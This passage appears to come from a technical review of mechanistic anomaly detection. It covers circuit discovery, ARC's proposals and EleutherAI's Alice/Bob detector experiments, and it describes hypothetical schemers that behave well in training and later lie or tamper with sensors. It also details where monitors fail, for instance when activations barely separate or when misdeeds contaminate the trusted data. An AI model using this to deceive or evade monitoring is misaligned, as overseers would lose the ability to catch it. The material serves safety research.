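Better data and better estimates would reduce this variation, but they can't make the answer unique if several circuits really fit. When Méloux and colleagues widened tiny networks like the one in their XOR experiment from two to five neurons per hidden layer, the median number of explanations (a circuit together with a reading of its neurons) rose from 38 to 910,000. They also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones and found 3,209 circuits that worked in its last few layers, which were three neurons wide.

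They point out that this may not matter if an explanation serves its purpose, such as predicting or controlling behaviour. For some purposes, any of the 3,209 would do. The choice matters more for anomaly detection, which relies on the circuit failing on inputs that nobody has checked, because circuits that agree on all the trusted data can fail on different inputs.

In the six-node network, node 1 alone gives the right output, and so do nodes 2 and 4 together. Suppose the network also has a third input that was always off in the trusted data and that flips node 1 when it is on. Turning it on flips the full network's output too. The circuit consisting of node 1 reproduces the flip, so there is no alarm, but the circuit consisting of nodes 2 and 4 doesn't, so the alarm sounds. If the third input flips node 2 instead, the results are reversed. Both circuits match the network perfectly on trusted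 data and neither contains a superfluous node, so no test on those data could show which one to use. The operators could run both and investigate whenever either fails to match the network, which would catch both kinds of tampering but raise more false alarms.

A label wouldn't settle the choice either, since "copies x₂" correctly describes node 1. The label might still help a person guess what could interfere with that node.

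### Circuits with guarantees

Two projects from 2026 replace some of these spot checks with proofs. Hadad and colleagues required a circuit's output to stay within a fixed tolerance of the full model's output on every input in a small neighbourhood around each example, not just on the example itself. To check this, they joined the model and a copy of the circuit into one network that gave both the same input, then ran a verifier, a program that proves limits on what a network can output. They deleted components as in an ordinary search, but kept a component whenever the verifier could not certify the circuit without it.

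| Images | Ordinary circuits that held throughout the neighbourhood | Average size, ordinary and verified | Average time, ordinary and verified |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 46.5% | 16.5 and 19.2 | 0.23 s and 2,971 s |
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 19.2% | 12.6 and 15.8 | 0.31 s and 612 s |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 27.6% | 28.9 and 29.6 | 0.11 s and 991 s |
| TaxiNet (runway views) | 9.5% | 5.8 and 6.8 | 0.01 s and 180 s |

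All the verified circuits held, by construction, and they were only slightly larger than the ordinary ones. The ordinary circuits had passed the usual test on sampled inputs, but most failed on other inputs very close to those. When a second set of experiments varied the ablation values instead of the inputs, between 33 and 63 percent of the ordinary circuits held.

Such a proof would rule out false alarms from a monitor near the trusted examples, as long as the alarm threshold was no lower than the tolerance. But these are small image classifiers, and Hadad and colleagues acknowledge that current verifiers can't handle state-of-the-art models.

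The other guarantee covers changes to the dataset. *Certified Circuits* (Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) ran an existing search on 1,000 random subsets of the data. In the paper's usual setting for images, each example had a 0.6 probability of being left out of a subset, and a component entered the final circuit only if more than 95 percent of the searches selected it. With 99.9 percent confidence, adding, removing or replacing any single example cannot change whether a component is included. Larger datasets allowed guarantees against up to 59 such edits. The method works with any search program and scales to ordinary models. In GPT-2 small, the certified circuit for the "Mary and John" task contained 13 percent of the model's edges, compared with 30 percent for ordinary EAP-IG, and both circuits completed all the prompts correctly.

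A circuit can be stable in this way without being faithful to the model. Anani and colleagues scored each image circuit by how often it recognised pictures of its own class. On a set of unusually hard photographs, the full network was right 7 percent of the time and the certified circuits 94 percent. The higher accuracy may be welcome in a classifier, but it shows that the circuits were doing something the full network was not. A circuit that labelled every picture "crocodile" would also get a perfect score on this measure for the crocodile class. A circuit used for monitoring has to agree with the model even when the model is wrong.

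### Does a label make an explanation easier to refute?

Researchers can use a label to choose new test cases. If head 9.9 copies names, it should also copy names that weren't in the original sentences, and it should do so in sentences about other subjects. Researchers can't tell from a list of edges which prompts are fair tests, so they have to use the dataset to define the circuit's scope.

Labels have this advantage only if researchers limit how they attach them to the network. A common way to test whether a network implements an algorithm is to find the part of its activations that corresponds to a step of the algorithm, replace that part with its value on another input, and see whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts. The correspondence is usually linear. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that if the correspondence can be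 any reversible function, however complicated, then a perfect match exists between any algorithm and any network that solves the task. The proof assumes, among other technical conditions, that every layer preserves all the information in the input.

They then trained such functions on Pythia language models, using the task of choosing between two names. The algorithm had one intermediate step, which recorded whether the names came in the order ABAB or ABBA. The match was perfect even for models with random weights, which had learned nothing. Testing on sentences with different names from the training sentences exposed the problem, because the match broke down.

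This result weakens labelled explanations more than unlabelled ones, because a bare subgraph isn't matched to any algorithm. A search that can only delete edges has less freedom than one that can also invent a correspondence between the network and an algorithm. It still has some freedom, as shown by the circuits that outperformed their own network. In both cases, researchers can address this by testing on inputs that differ from the search data in ways they chose beforehand, such as new names or new templates. They need some idea of what the circuit is for, but they can use that idea to design the dataset without labelling the nodes.

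Other checks don't depend on knowing a node's meaning. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, note that a feature can have a good description in words even if the network doesn't use it. They also cite evidence that features whose directions barely moved from their random starting points score close to fully trained ones on several standard evaluations. Ablation tests whether the network uses a feature, and it is more informative with a control. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) describes a control for labelled groups of features, which compares intervening on the group with intervening on the same number of random features in the same layers, chosen from outside all the labelled groups. The same comparison works for an unlabelled group that a search program picked.

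### Checking attribution graphs

Attribution graphs need a different test because part of their agreement with the model is built in. Ameisen and colleagues' graphs include error nodes, which correct for the difference between the model's MLP blocks and their substitute. An unpruned graph therefore adds up to the model's actual output on the prompt it was built for, however poor the substitute is. Running the substitute without these corrections is a more revealing test. When Ameisen and colleagues did this with their largest substitute for an 18-layer language model, its most likely next token matched the original model's on about half of a varied set of prompts.

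*DifFRACT* (2026) applies this test to an image generator. It replaces all 32 MLP blocks at once, leaves attention unchanged, adds no corrections, and compares the generated images with the original model's on 512 prompts. The blocks' individual normalised errors ranged from 0.04 to 0.30 for the part of the model that handles the image. Testing the blocks separately would be too lenient, because each block passes its errors on to the next. Shi and colleagues list this accumulation of errors among the documented failures of such methods.

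A substitute can also produce the right output through a different computation from the original's. Researchers can check for this by changing a feature in the original model and seeing whether the later effects match the graph's edges. This test doesn't require labels either, since the graph predicts each effect as a number.

### How much of the model must an explanation cover?

In the 2023 dialogue *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?*, several researchers argued about the standard an explanation should meet. One sceptic questioned whether language models contain any induction heads, meaning heads that the hypothesis "they do induction" explains well. One could test the label by replacing such a head with a few lines of code that perform strict induction (after "A B … A", predict "B") and measuring how much of the loss this recovers compared with replacing the head's output by its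 average. The sceptic guessed 10 to 20 percent, and another participant thought this fitted their results from causal scrubbing. The best example the field's defender could offer was a head in GPT-2 small that lowers the score of words already in the text. Its description recovered 77 percent of the head's effect over the full range of text, and a more specific version recovered 30 to 40 percent.

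The sceptic wanted an explanation to recover about 99 percent of a large model's performance. Measured from a crude baseline such as word frequencies, GPT-2 small already achieves most of GPT-4's improvement, because so much of prediction is basic grammar and common phrases. An explanation that recovered 90 percent of GPT-4's performance might therefore cover only what weaker and safer models also do. The sceptic roughly estimated that recovering less than 98 percent was equivalent to falling back to GPT-3.5.

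The defender found this point compelling but didn't accept the figure. The defender argued that much of the difference between two models might lie in a few crucial places that researchers could study directly, and that some of the missing performance might be damage from the ablation itself, which puts the model into states it never normally enters. The sceptic saw no reason to rule out that the explanation was simply wrong. They agreed more closely about the most ambitious goal, listing all of a model's features to rule out a deceptive one. The defender thought this would need something like 99.9 percent.

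The models in that argument are now old, and researchers have since measured much more, though mostly in other units. Ameisen and colleagues' figure of one half is the share of tokens that match, and the perfect scores for certified circuits in GPT-2 small come from narrow tasks. Neither is a share of the loss on ordinary text, so neither settles the dispute.

The low figures for induction heads measure how well a short description can replace a component, whereas an unlabelled circuit contains the component itself. Researchers can therefore raise the percentage of loss recovered as far as they like by adding edges, up to 100 percent for the whole model. But the extra edges can make a detector miss tampering. In the SmartVault example, adding nodes 4 and 5 to the subgraph would make it match the predictor on every input, and the screen in front of the camera would no longer set off the alarm.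 A detector needs a circuit whose errors on trusted inputs are small compared with its errors on tampering, and no percentage of loss recovered on trusted data can establish that.

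## Whether departing from the usual mechanism means danger

Even a stable, faithful circuit can only show that an input left the usual route. Jenner's second premise is that leaving it signals danger, which is not part of the definition of a mechanistic anomaly. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators*, define the term using a *heuristic estimator*, a hypothetical algorithm G that estimates a mathematical quantity from a set of formal arguments Π. Let L(x, M(x)) be the loss of model M on input x, which is low when the output looks good. Researchers first look for arguments that explain why the average loss is low on the training data. Then, for a new input x\* on which the loss is also low, they compute

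G(L(x\*, M(x\*)) | Π).

If the estimate is low, the old arguments cover the new input. If it is high, M did well for a reason that Π leaves out, and the detector flags x\*. In one of the paper's examples, a financial assistant usually gets a low loss by making good decisions, but on one input it gets a low loss by laundering money in a way the loss function misses. The detector might also flag an honest but entirely new investment strategy. Introducing an interview with Mark Xu, Filan (2023) described relating anomalies to bad behaviour as one of the approach's core problems.

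The premise can fail because harmless behaviour takes a new route, or because harmful behaviour takes the old one.

### A model that predicts what people will believe

The reader who objected to Jenner's introduction was worried about harm that occurs through the usual mechanism. Suppose developers train a model to report whether the diamond is safe. It might become a *direct translator*, which reports what the model itself represents as true, or a *human simulator*, which reports what a person would conclude from the camera images. A human simulator only has to predict one answer, not imitate a whole person, and language models are already good at predicting how people respond.

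The invented six-node predictor shows when this defeats the subgraph test. Add a node 7, which takes the predicted image from node 6 and represents whether an observer would call the diamond safe. A search on trusted data returns nodes 1, 2, 3, 6 and 7, so it has found the simulator. When a robber puts up a screen, the full network still predicts that the observer will say "safe". Ablating nodes 4 and 5 makes node 6 predict an empty vault, which changes node 7's answer and sets off the alarm. The simulator circuit gives the wrong kind of report, but the test still detects the mechanism that fooled the observer. *A bird's eye view of ARC's research* describes the same hope, that when a model reports what a deceived person would think, an abnormal mechanism will have produced the report.

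The objection succeeds if researchers explain only the last step, from image to report, since that step works normally even when the image is misleading. It also succeeds if the predictor uses the same general machinery to draw screens and diamonds, because the trusted circuit can then already handle the screen.

The reader wanted labels for cases that people can't judge, but *exclusion fine-tuning*, one of the alternatives Jenner mentioned, uses no labels on the nodes. The technique comes from Redwood Research's *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023), which introduces four text datasets in which a model predicts several measurements of the same outcome. If the measurements disagree, someone has tampered with some but not all of them. Researchers train a probe, a small classifier on the model's last layer, to separate trusted examples from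 these inconsistent ones, using only those two groups. They then use the probe on cases where every measurement looks good.

Redwood Research's summary, *Benchmarks for detecting measurement tampering*, reports that this "sometimes generalizes" to successful tampering. *Measurement tampering detection as a special case of weak-to-strong generalization* suggests a possible reason. When the outcome is real, the measurements may agree through the same mechanism as in trusted cases, whereas successful tampering makes them agree through a different one. The method uses labels on data instead of labels on nodes. People vouch for the trusted examples, and disagreement between sensors identifies the tampered ones.

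Jenner was far from confident that such methods would work, but thought that using interpretability to solve measurement tampering was also speculative, and that the two approaches might not fail together. A detector with a broad enough trusted set could catch rare, high-stakes failures without either approach.

A reader of Christiano's 2022 essay raised a harder version of the problem. The model's concept of a lasting object might match the human concept on all the trusted data but differ from it later, so a thief could exploit the difference while the usual explanation still held. Christiano replied that the test would consider every partial explanation that accounts for the trusted data, so one of them could also cover the theft without defeating the test, as long as another didn't. He asked for a concrete story of what makes the stolen diamond look undisturbed, and doubted that anyone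 could give one in which the usual explanation still applied.

Another reader complained that this made the approach unfalsifiable, because the usual explanation by definition doesn't cover a predictor that represents the diamond as stolen. Christiano answered that many steps of the plan could fail. He also said it depends on a claim that could be false, namely that the model doesn't know anything odd is happening if every small explanation of the trusted behaviour also covers a new input. This claim is about formal explanations that nobody can yet write down, so it gives little support to a test that uses one particular subgraph.

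### Good behaviour that has never happened before

Harmless novelty causes the opposite error, a false alarm. A researcher who left the Alignment Research Center in January 2025, sceptical of its plans, describes a robber who sends a swarm of nanobots, which never appear in the trusted data, to steal the diamond. An honest AI builds its own swarm and shoots down the robber's, and the diamond falls back into place without leaving the vault. The researcher found it hard to believe that any boundary would class camera tampering as abnormal and this rescue as normal.

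This difficulty arises with the invented predictor. Suppose separate nodes represent the rescue and hardly vary on trusted inputs, so the search leaves them out. The full network gives a 0.96 probability that the camera will show a diamond. The subgraph, which represents the theft but not the rescue, gives 0.05. The error is 2.71, the same as for the screen.

The critic's colleagues accepted that some honest actions would set off false alarms but disagreed with the critic about how often. The critic expected one whenever a robber brought a somewhat different drill, while the colleagues thought it would take something much stranger. Because there was no working algorithm, the critic wasn't sure the two sides really disagreed. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* tested simpler detectors, which separated anomalies from normal cases well on some tasks but not all.

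Christiano's earlier essay for the Alignment Research Center put the problem more plainly. If nobody tries to steal the diamond in the trusted data, the detector may flag any clever defence just as it flags tampering. One reader thought this was the typical case for important uses of AI, since a new cancer drug can't cure patients for the normal reason if there have been no cures before. As a partial answer, the reader suggested applying the test to the evidence of health instead of to the cure, because a patient whose health has a new cause still looks healthy for the normal reason.

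Christiano similarly replied that an AI could use plans no person understands, as long as the camera still shows the diamond through the usual mechanism. How much freedom this gives the AI depends on how its internal computation is organised. He also thought that for some purposes, such as catching a deceptive model, people could simply flag unfamiliar situations and check them.

Flagging every departure from the usual mechanism is practical only if harmless departures are rare. Suppose that out of 10,000 plans, one involves tampering and 200 involve harmless but unfamiliar actions. If a detector flags all 201, operators still need another way to find the one that involves tampering.

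### One motive behind good and bad conduct

A *schemer* is a model that behaves well because good behaviour currently serves its own goals. Christiano's example is a video predictor that chooses the outputs it expects to lead to the most paperclips. During training it concludes that it must predict accurately to survive, but once deployed it gives false predictions to help a robot rebellion.

The critic objected that the model would be acting for its usual reason throughout, since it always does whatever will help it gain power in the long run. If "the usual reason" is defined narrowly enough to exclude the attack, honest behaviour in new situations may also set off alarms, but a broad definition lets the attack pass. The critic saw no reason to assume that any definition would avoid both errors.

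Christiano's answer depends on what varies. Suppose that the model first decides whether to be honest and then computes an answer:

answer = belief, if the decision is "be honest"; otherwise, whatever best serves the plan.

On the trusted data, the model always decides to be honest, so an explanation can treat that decision as a constant and still account for every answer. The answers differ only because the model's beliefs differ. When the model decides to lie, this explanation still predicts the honest answer. The model gives a different one, so the detector flags the input. This works even though the same parts of the network help produce both honest answers and lies.

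Jenner likewise argued that "it pursues its own goals" is too shallow an explanation. A sufficient one would also have to account for why the model believes a particular output serves those goals, and during an attack it would have to mention the model's belief that it can now succeed. A simple circuit search might enforce this automatically. The search leaves out the model's estimate of its chances if that estimate never changes on the trusted data, because ablating it then has no effect. But if the estimate varies and affects ordinary decisions, the search keeps it, and the trusted circuit will contain the calculation that later leads to an attack.

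Jenner found it frightening that the trusted data in this situation would come from a model that was already scheming. People would need to be very confident in a detector before relying on it as the only defence against such a model.

Christiano also used a test for prime numbers to suggest a more general reason to expect that algorithms can tell mechanisms apart. If n is prime, then xⁿ − x is divisible by n for every whole number x. A few composite numbers, such as 561, also pass this test for every x, so a program that checks the rule can accept a number for either of two reasons. A small change to the test efficiently separates the two. Christiano wrote that he knew of no case where two mechanisms were clearly distinct but no efficient algorithm could distinguish them, though he had no general account of why this would hold. ARC's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?*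 argues that the question matters because, if tampering with sensors is easier than achieving the real goal, developers who select plans by their predicted results may end up with powerful systems that find creative ways to tamper.

Even a correct alarm may come too late. Christiano hoped that people could shut the system down, examine the flagged case with a slow, trusted process, and retrain the model on it. But he acknowledged that in some high-stakes situations a temporary shutdown could cause a catastrophe, or people might be unable to judge the case. A reader added that repeated retraining could select for models that no longer set off the detector. Christiano said that a model that learned quickly would need only a few corrections, which would reduce that selection pressure without removing it.

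### Misdeeds in the trusted data

A schemer might also commit small, unnoticed offences during training. If it later attacked through the same mechanism, the data that define normal behaviour would already include examples of that mechanism being used for offences.

Christiano's allowance for tampering, the 0.1 percent in the earlier example, was meant for imperfect data. Call the allowance ε, and suppose that separate mechanisms each account for a fixed share of the good-looking outcomes. For an input that works purely through mechanism *k*, the test reduces to a simple rule:

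alarm if the share of mechanism *k* is at most ε.

Suppose the model falsified some records in the trusted data, and this accounts for 0.5 percent of the good-looking outcomes. With ε at 0.1 percent, no set of mechanisms can account for 99.9 percent of those outcomes without including falsification, so the detector treats a much larger fraud by the same mechanism as normal. Raising ε to 1 percent makes the detector flag the fraud again, but it then also flags every honest mechanism with a share of 1 percent or less. The rule measures only how common a mechanism is, so people have to supply the judgement that anything common enough is innocent.

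The Alignment Research Center essay gives an extreme case in which ε is one in a billion and a billion honest mechanisms contribute equally. Each mechanism falls within the error that ε allows, so even ordinary inputs cause alarms. Christiano thought such errors were manageable. Developers could reduce ε by preparing cleaner data, or ask the AI for plans that rely on different mechanisms in about the usual proportions. He also required the partial explanations to work like terms picked from a sum. If they could accept or reject individual cases freely, some explanation would fit any new input.

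The critic thought it was probably impossible to collect data that is both diverse enough to cover normal behaviour and clean enough to contain no misbehaviour. Adding unusual cases to the data prevents false alarms like the nanobot one, but somebody has to rule out misbehaviour in each added case.

### Half-finished tampering

The Alignment Research Center has proposed a way to distinguish tampering from harmless novelty, even when the good behaviour is unfamiliar. An early version, in Christiano's essay, adds a pressure plate under the diamond. If the diamond is safe, the camera and the plate agree because both readings have the same cause, whether nobody tried to steal it or a clever defence stopped the thief. If a robber fakes both readings, they agree without that common cause. The detector looks for an explanation that accounts for each reading separately and for their usual agreement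 on trusted data. It flags a new input if such an explanation fails to account for the agreement there.

According to the former researcher, the centre's later proposal relies on the fact that half-finished tampering usually leaves the sensors inconsistent. Suppose the predictor could forecast what would happen if the AI carried out only some of its planned actions. This invented example has two cameras and a robber who is about to enter:

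| Plan | Actions kept | Camera 1 | Camera 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lock the door and call a guard | Both | Diamond | Diamond |
| Lock the door and call a guard | Guard only, who arrives too late | Empty vault | Empty vault |
| Let the robber in and put a screen in front of each camera | All | Diamond | Diamond |
| Let the robber in and put a screen in front of each camera | All but the second screen | Diamond | Empty vault |

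The detector rejects a plan if any subset of its actions makes the two cameras disagree. Incomplete tampering causes such a disagreement, whereas an incomplete defence may fail but both cameras show the failure. Exclusion fine-tuning has to collect examples of failed tampering, while this method would create them by deleting actions. In principle, it would also accept the honest nanobots, since an unfinished rescue leaves the vault visibly empty.

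The critic thought the idea clever but had four doubts about it. One was that nobody knows how to carry it out, or why it needs the centre's theory of explanations. If the plan were in English, people could delete half the sentences and run the predictor again. If the plan were in a language that only the AI understands, they could still delete pieces at random or add noise to the model's activations. The critic thought these experiments were promising in their own right.

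The critic was less worried about the number of subsets. A plan with 30 actions has 2³⁰ subsets, or about a billion, but the critic expected that an efficient search could avoid trying them all.

Delegation is harder to deal with. If the AI hires people to tamper with every camera, deleting the action "hire them" removes the whole scheme, so the cameras never disagree. The centre hopes to delete parts of the explanation instead, such as the step where the hired people reach the second camera. The critic couldn't see what this would mean in general. An honest defence also depends on gravity being constant, and it isn't clear whether the predicted picture would remain consistent without that fact.

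The last doubt is that the detector may reject an honest AI's plan when the robber is trying to tamper with the cameras. Suppose the AI defends each camera. Deleting half of its actions leaves half the cameras undefended, the robber alters those, and the pictures disagree. The detector then rejects the plan, although it was protecting both the diamond and the pictures. The centre acknowledged this weakness and had no solution to it at the time.

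The critic still thought the lack of any known implementation was a bigger problem than these cases. In 2026, Winer wrote for the Alignment Research Center that working anomaly detection would solve both deceptive alignment and reward hacking (getting a high score without doing what the score was meant to measure). But he had no idea how it would work, and had the impression that none of his colleagues did either.

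### A slow model as the standard

*Safe distillation* avoids having to decide what counts as unusual. As Christiano and colleagues set it up, developers have a slow model *s* that they trust to behave well on unfamiliar inputs, and a fast model *f* that they don't trust. Both learned the same task and give similar outputs on the training data. Researchers look for arguments Π that explain the similarity, so that

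G(E[‖f(x) − s(x)‖²] | Π)

is low. This is the estimated average of the squared distance between the two outputs. On a new input, the estimator would use Π and the internal activations of *f* to predict what *s* would have answered, without running *s*. If *f* gives a significantly different answer, the detector flags it.

An anomaly now means that *f* does something *s* would not have done, so the nanobot rescue is not an anomaly if *s* would also have chosen it. *A bird's eye view of ARC's research* treats the method as a variant of anomaly detection that requires a formal specification of what people want to learn from the model. The trusted model *s* provides that specification, so people have to judge whether to trust *s* instead of which inputs to trust.

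The prediction might be possible at the speed of *f*, because *f* has learned to solve the same problems and its activations may already contain the information needed to predict *s*. The critic agreed that this problem is easier than general anomaly detection but doubted that having *s* would help much. The plan was vague: match parts of the two models that play the same role. Such parts may not exist. For example, if *f* is a strong chess network and *s* is an exhaustive search through future moves, they often choose the same move, but the critic couldn't imagine matching the activations of *f* to the steps of the search. It may be equally hard to match a model that answers in a single pass with one that writes out long chains of reasoning, searches the web or consults people. The critic concluded that researchers would have to solve general anomaly detection anyway, using examples of normal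 behaviour instead of a precise definition.

### Which failures labels would cure

Labels would help most when an unfamiliar mechanism is harmless. A person could dismiss the alarm if the unfamiliar part of the network were labelled as representing a rescue, or reject the plan if it were labelled "screen in front of the camera". Labelling the trusted circuit in advance wouldn't provide this information, because operators need it about the nodes outside that circuit. Labels also help only if people have a concept for what the nodes represent and can judge whether the action is acceptable.

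For the human simulator, a correct label would give a warning before any tampering. But "the diamond is safe" and "an observer would say the diamond is safe" fit node 7 equally well on trusted data, because the two always agree there. To choose between the labels, researchers would need cases in which the observer is wrong, or evidence about how the node computes its value. If they can produce such cases, they can also use them to test an unlabelled detector.

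Labels have a clearer advantage with schemers and contaminated data. An unlabelled detector flags only departures from normal behaviour, so it would miss a harmful mechanism that was common from the beginning. An accurate label such as "checks whether anyone is watching" could reveal that mechanism even when the model is behaving as usual. A person would still have to decide whether the model was using it to deceive anyone.

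A label can't mark a distinction that isn't present in the network. If the same general planning machinery produces both honest help and a later attack, an accurate description of that machinery would fit both. People would also have to know what the model was planning on the particular input, which a label for a node in a circuit doesn't tell them.

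## Experiments in monitoring with unlabelled internals

The vault examples used imaginary networks designed to make the argument clear. Researchers have also tested unlabelled detectors on real language models. Some detectors learn only from trusted data, as Jenner proposed, without examples of the behaviour they are meant to catch. Others learn from outputs that a person, a program or another model has marked as right or wrong, although nobody names the nodes.

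In *FACADE*, Pai, Carranza and colleagues (2023) proposed an early circuit-based detector. It would group a network's activations into clusters, use automated circuit discovery to find the circuits that form each cluster, and measure how each circuit changes the clusters' size and shape. It would treat circuits with unusual effects as possible signs of an attack, without anyone having to say what a cluster or circuit meant. The paper included no test of the detector, and later experiments mostly used simpler measurements.

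### Alice and Bob

In 2023 EleutherAI, a non-profit AI research group, built language models with a known anomaly. It trained them to answer questions as accurately as possible when the prompt began with "Alice:" and by a faulty rule when it began with "Bob:". Bob's rule gives the right answer to some questions, so a correct output doesn't reveal which method the model used. A detector learns what is normal from Alice prompts alone and then has to pick out the Bob prompts.

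The usual measure of success is AUROC, the chance that the detector gives a random Bob prompt a higher score than a random Alice prompt. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. The first detectors averaged 0.95, but a detector could have reached 1 on this task just by checking whether the prompt contained "Alice" or "Bob".

The group therefore made the task harder. It chose 16 names to go with correct answers and 16 to go with the faulty rule. The trusted data used only four of the Alice-like names, with the easiest quarter of the questions. The test data used twelve other names of each kind, with the hardest quarter. Even the honest test prompts now differed from everything in the trusted data, so the detector had to let unfamiliar prompts pass if they were honest, like the harmless but unfamiliar plans in the vault.

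EleutherAI fine-tuned Mistral 7B on 12 sets of questions and kept the ten on which the model learned to treat the two kinds of name differently. Five of these were arithmetic. The others asked about the populations of cities, the hemisphere a city is in, science, the sentiment of a text, and whether one sentence follows from another. The 2025 paper from this work, *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* by Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose, also covers Llama 3.1 8B, a somewhat more capable model.

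### Measuring how unusual an input is

The simplest detectors use plain statistics of the activations. EleutherAI recorded the residual stream at a given layer for every trusted prompt, then calculated the mean μ and the covariance matrix Σ, which contains how much each number varies and how the numbers vary together. The *Mahalanobis distance* of a new activation *a* is

d(*a*) = √[(*a* − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (*a* − μ)].

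This is the ordinary distance from the mean, rescaled so that a departure counts for more in directions where trusted activations hardly vary. In an invented example, two neurons each have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and their correlation is 0.9. The distance is about 1.5 if both have the value 1.5, but about 6.7 if one is at 1.5 and the other at −1.5. The second distance is larger because that combination almost never occurs on trusted data, even though each value is ordinary by itself.

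*Attribution features* measure how much each attention head affects the answer. The researchers used attribution patching to estimate how much the difference between the "Yes" and "No" logits would change if they replaced a head's output with its average. This gave them a list of estimated effects for each layer, one per head, and they looked for unusual lists in the same way as they looked for unusual activations.

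EleutherAI suggested a case where features' effects on the output could be more informative than their activity. A model might compute both Alice's answer and Bob's answer on every prompt and choose between them at the end. The same features could then be active for both names, but how much each feature affected the output would depend on the name.

The researchers also scored both kinds of measurement using the *local outlier factor*, which compares how isolated a point is with how isolated its nearest neighbours are. Unlike the Mahalanobis distance, it can handle trusted data that form several separate groups.

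### What the detectors found

EleutherAI's first update on the harder task gave an average AUROC of 0.871 for the Mahalanobis distance on plain activations. The best attribution features reached about 0.85. The averages hide large differences between tasks, as these results for Mistral show:

| Questions | Activations, Mahalanobis distance | Attribution, local outlier factor |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 1.000 | 0.997 |
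| Multiplication | 1.000 | 0.900 |
| Modular addition | 1.000 | 0.885 |
| Population of a city | 1.000 | 0.909 |
| Hemisphere of a city | 0.988 | 0.853 |
| Whether one sentence follows from another | 0.568 | 0.925 |

Plain activations did slightly or clearly better in five of these rows. In the last row they were little better than guessing, while the attribution features worked well. Every method performed poorly on the science and sentiment questions.

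These scores combine all the layers. On city populations, the Mahalanobis distance had an average score of only 0.635 on individual layers but a perfect score when the researchers combined them. An operator with no examples of the anomaly could not have known which layers to use.

The detectors did not depend on wrong answers. The Mahalanobis distance scored 0.866 on questions where Alice and Bob would give the same answer and 0.856 on questions where they would disagree. This is direct evidence that a detector can flag an ordinary-looking output produced by an unusual process, at least when developers have trained that process into the model.

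The 2025 paper reports somewhat different averages. Its last row is for a method called quantum entropy, which used the test prompts as well as the trusted ones. The anomalous test prompts were not labelled, but the method could find the directions in which the test prompts as a group varied more than the trusted data, and give those directions extra weight.

| Detector | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
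|---|---|---|
| Activations, Mahalanobis distance | 0.816 | 0.741 |
| Activations, local outlier factor | 0.846 | 0.762 |
| Attribution, Mahalanobis distance | 0.827 | 0.639 |
| Attribution, local outlier factor | 0.850 | 0.730 |
| Activations, quantum entropy with test data | 0.936 | 0.791 |

Among the detectors limited to trusted data, attribution features were slightly ahead on Mistral and behind on Llama. They never gave a consistent advantage, and simply combining them with activations didn't help.

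The two scores for quantum entropy are higher partly because Bob always follows one rule for a given set of questions, so the test prompts contain many examples of the same anomaly. EleutherAI pointed out that access to test data might be less useful if there were many kinds of anomaly and each appeared only once or twice. Test data would also come too late for a failure that operators have to catch the first time it happens.

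### When the detectors failed

The results for Llama were worse than the averages suggest. Its arithmetic scores were as good as Mistral's, but on city populations the best detector scored 0.987 for Mistral and only 0.581 for Llama. On some other tasks, the detectors had little to detect because Llama had not learned to behave differently for Bob on the hard questions. But on the city populations and sentiment tasks, Llama had learned the difference and the detectors still performed poorly.

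In a second update, EleutherAI concluded that a model could develop anomalous behaviour that matters in practice without these methods reliably detecting it. The group then gave the work lower priority.

One measurement accounted for much of the pattern. Let μ_A and μ_B be the average activations for Alice and Bob prompts at some layer. The separation between them is

S = ‖μ_A − μ_B‖² ÷ total variance of the activations.

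No detector in the 2025 paper did well when S was below 0.01, and few did badly when it was above 0.1. The detectors worked when Bob's activations were far from Alice's, but a model can follow a different rule without its activations differing much. Calculating S also requires known Bob prompts, so operators who have only trusted data can't use it to find out whether their detector will work.

Question difficulty caused a separate problem. When EleutherAI plotted the activations for city populations halfway through Mistral, the direction of greatest variation separated Bob prompts from Alice prompts, and the second separated easy trusted questions from hard honest ones. Distance from the trusted mean can increase along either direction, but only the first is related to Bob. The accidental shift was even larger for the science questions, where the answer to nearly all the easy ones was "true"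 and the answer to nearly all the hard ones was "false", so an honest answer to a hard question was itself unusual.

The group also tried features found by auxiliary networks called sparse autoencoders. One detector counted the features that were active on a new prompt but had never been active on trusted data. This method suits unlabelled features, since a program only has to keep a list of their numbers. On Llama it scored 0.737, almost the same as the Mahalanobis distance on raw activations. The two methods' scores correlated at 0.99 across tasks and layers, so the two methods mostly captured the same information. However, the researchers had trained the autoencoders on the original Llama, and features trained on the quirky version might have represented Bob's behaviour better.

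An exploratory test on images had a similar result. The Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of around 0.8 at detecting images altered to fool an ordinary classifier. When the classifier had been trained to resist such alterations, the distance did no better than chance, and attribution features did only slightly better.

### How much this says about circuits

None of these detectors used a circuit, so none ran the subgraph test that Jenner proposed. Attribution features estimate the importance of each attention head separately. They leave out the connections between heads, and the versions tested here also left out the MLP blocks.

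A further experiment by EleutherAI suggests that examining only attention heads can miss important parts of the network. The researchers took pairs of prompts that differed only in the name and estimated the effect of patching each edge of the network from one prompt into the other. On several sets of questions, a single edge between the MLP blocks of layers 30 and 31 had a large effect on whether the model answered like Alice or like Bob. The search needed known Bob prompts, so it was not a detector.

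The experiments are therefore evidence against a weaker idea, that any information about which parts affect the output will improve on plain statistics, but they provide little evidence about Jenner's test. There is some reason to expect that a better causal method could add something, because the attribution and activation detectors succeeded on partly different tasks. Their scores had a correlation of 0.60, and attribution did far better on the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. But the Mahalanobis distance needs only a mean and a covariance matrix, so a circuit detector would have to beat it by enough to justify the search for circuits.

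### Comparing inputs by changing the weights

Detectors that read a model's internals can become less accurate when someone designs an input or a model to keep the activations looking normal. Keenan and colleagues responded by building a detector that uses trusted data but not activations. Their method changes the model's weights slightly, in many ways, and records how the loss on each input changes. If two inputs rely on the same mechanism, weight changes that raise the loss on one should also raise it on the other.

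For a new input *x*, let ŷ be the answer the model actually gave. The usual score is

score(*x*) = average over trusted examples *z* of corr[loss(*z*; *w*), loss(*x*, ŷ; *w*)],

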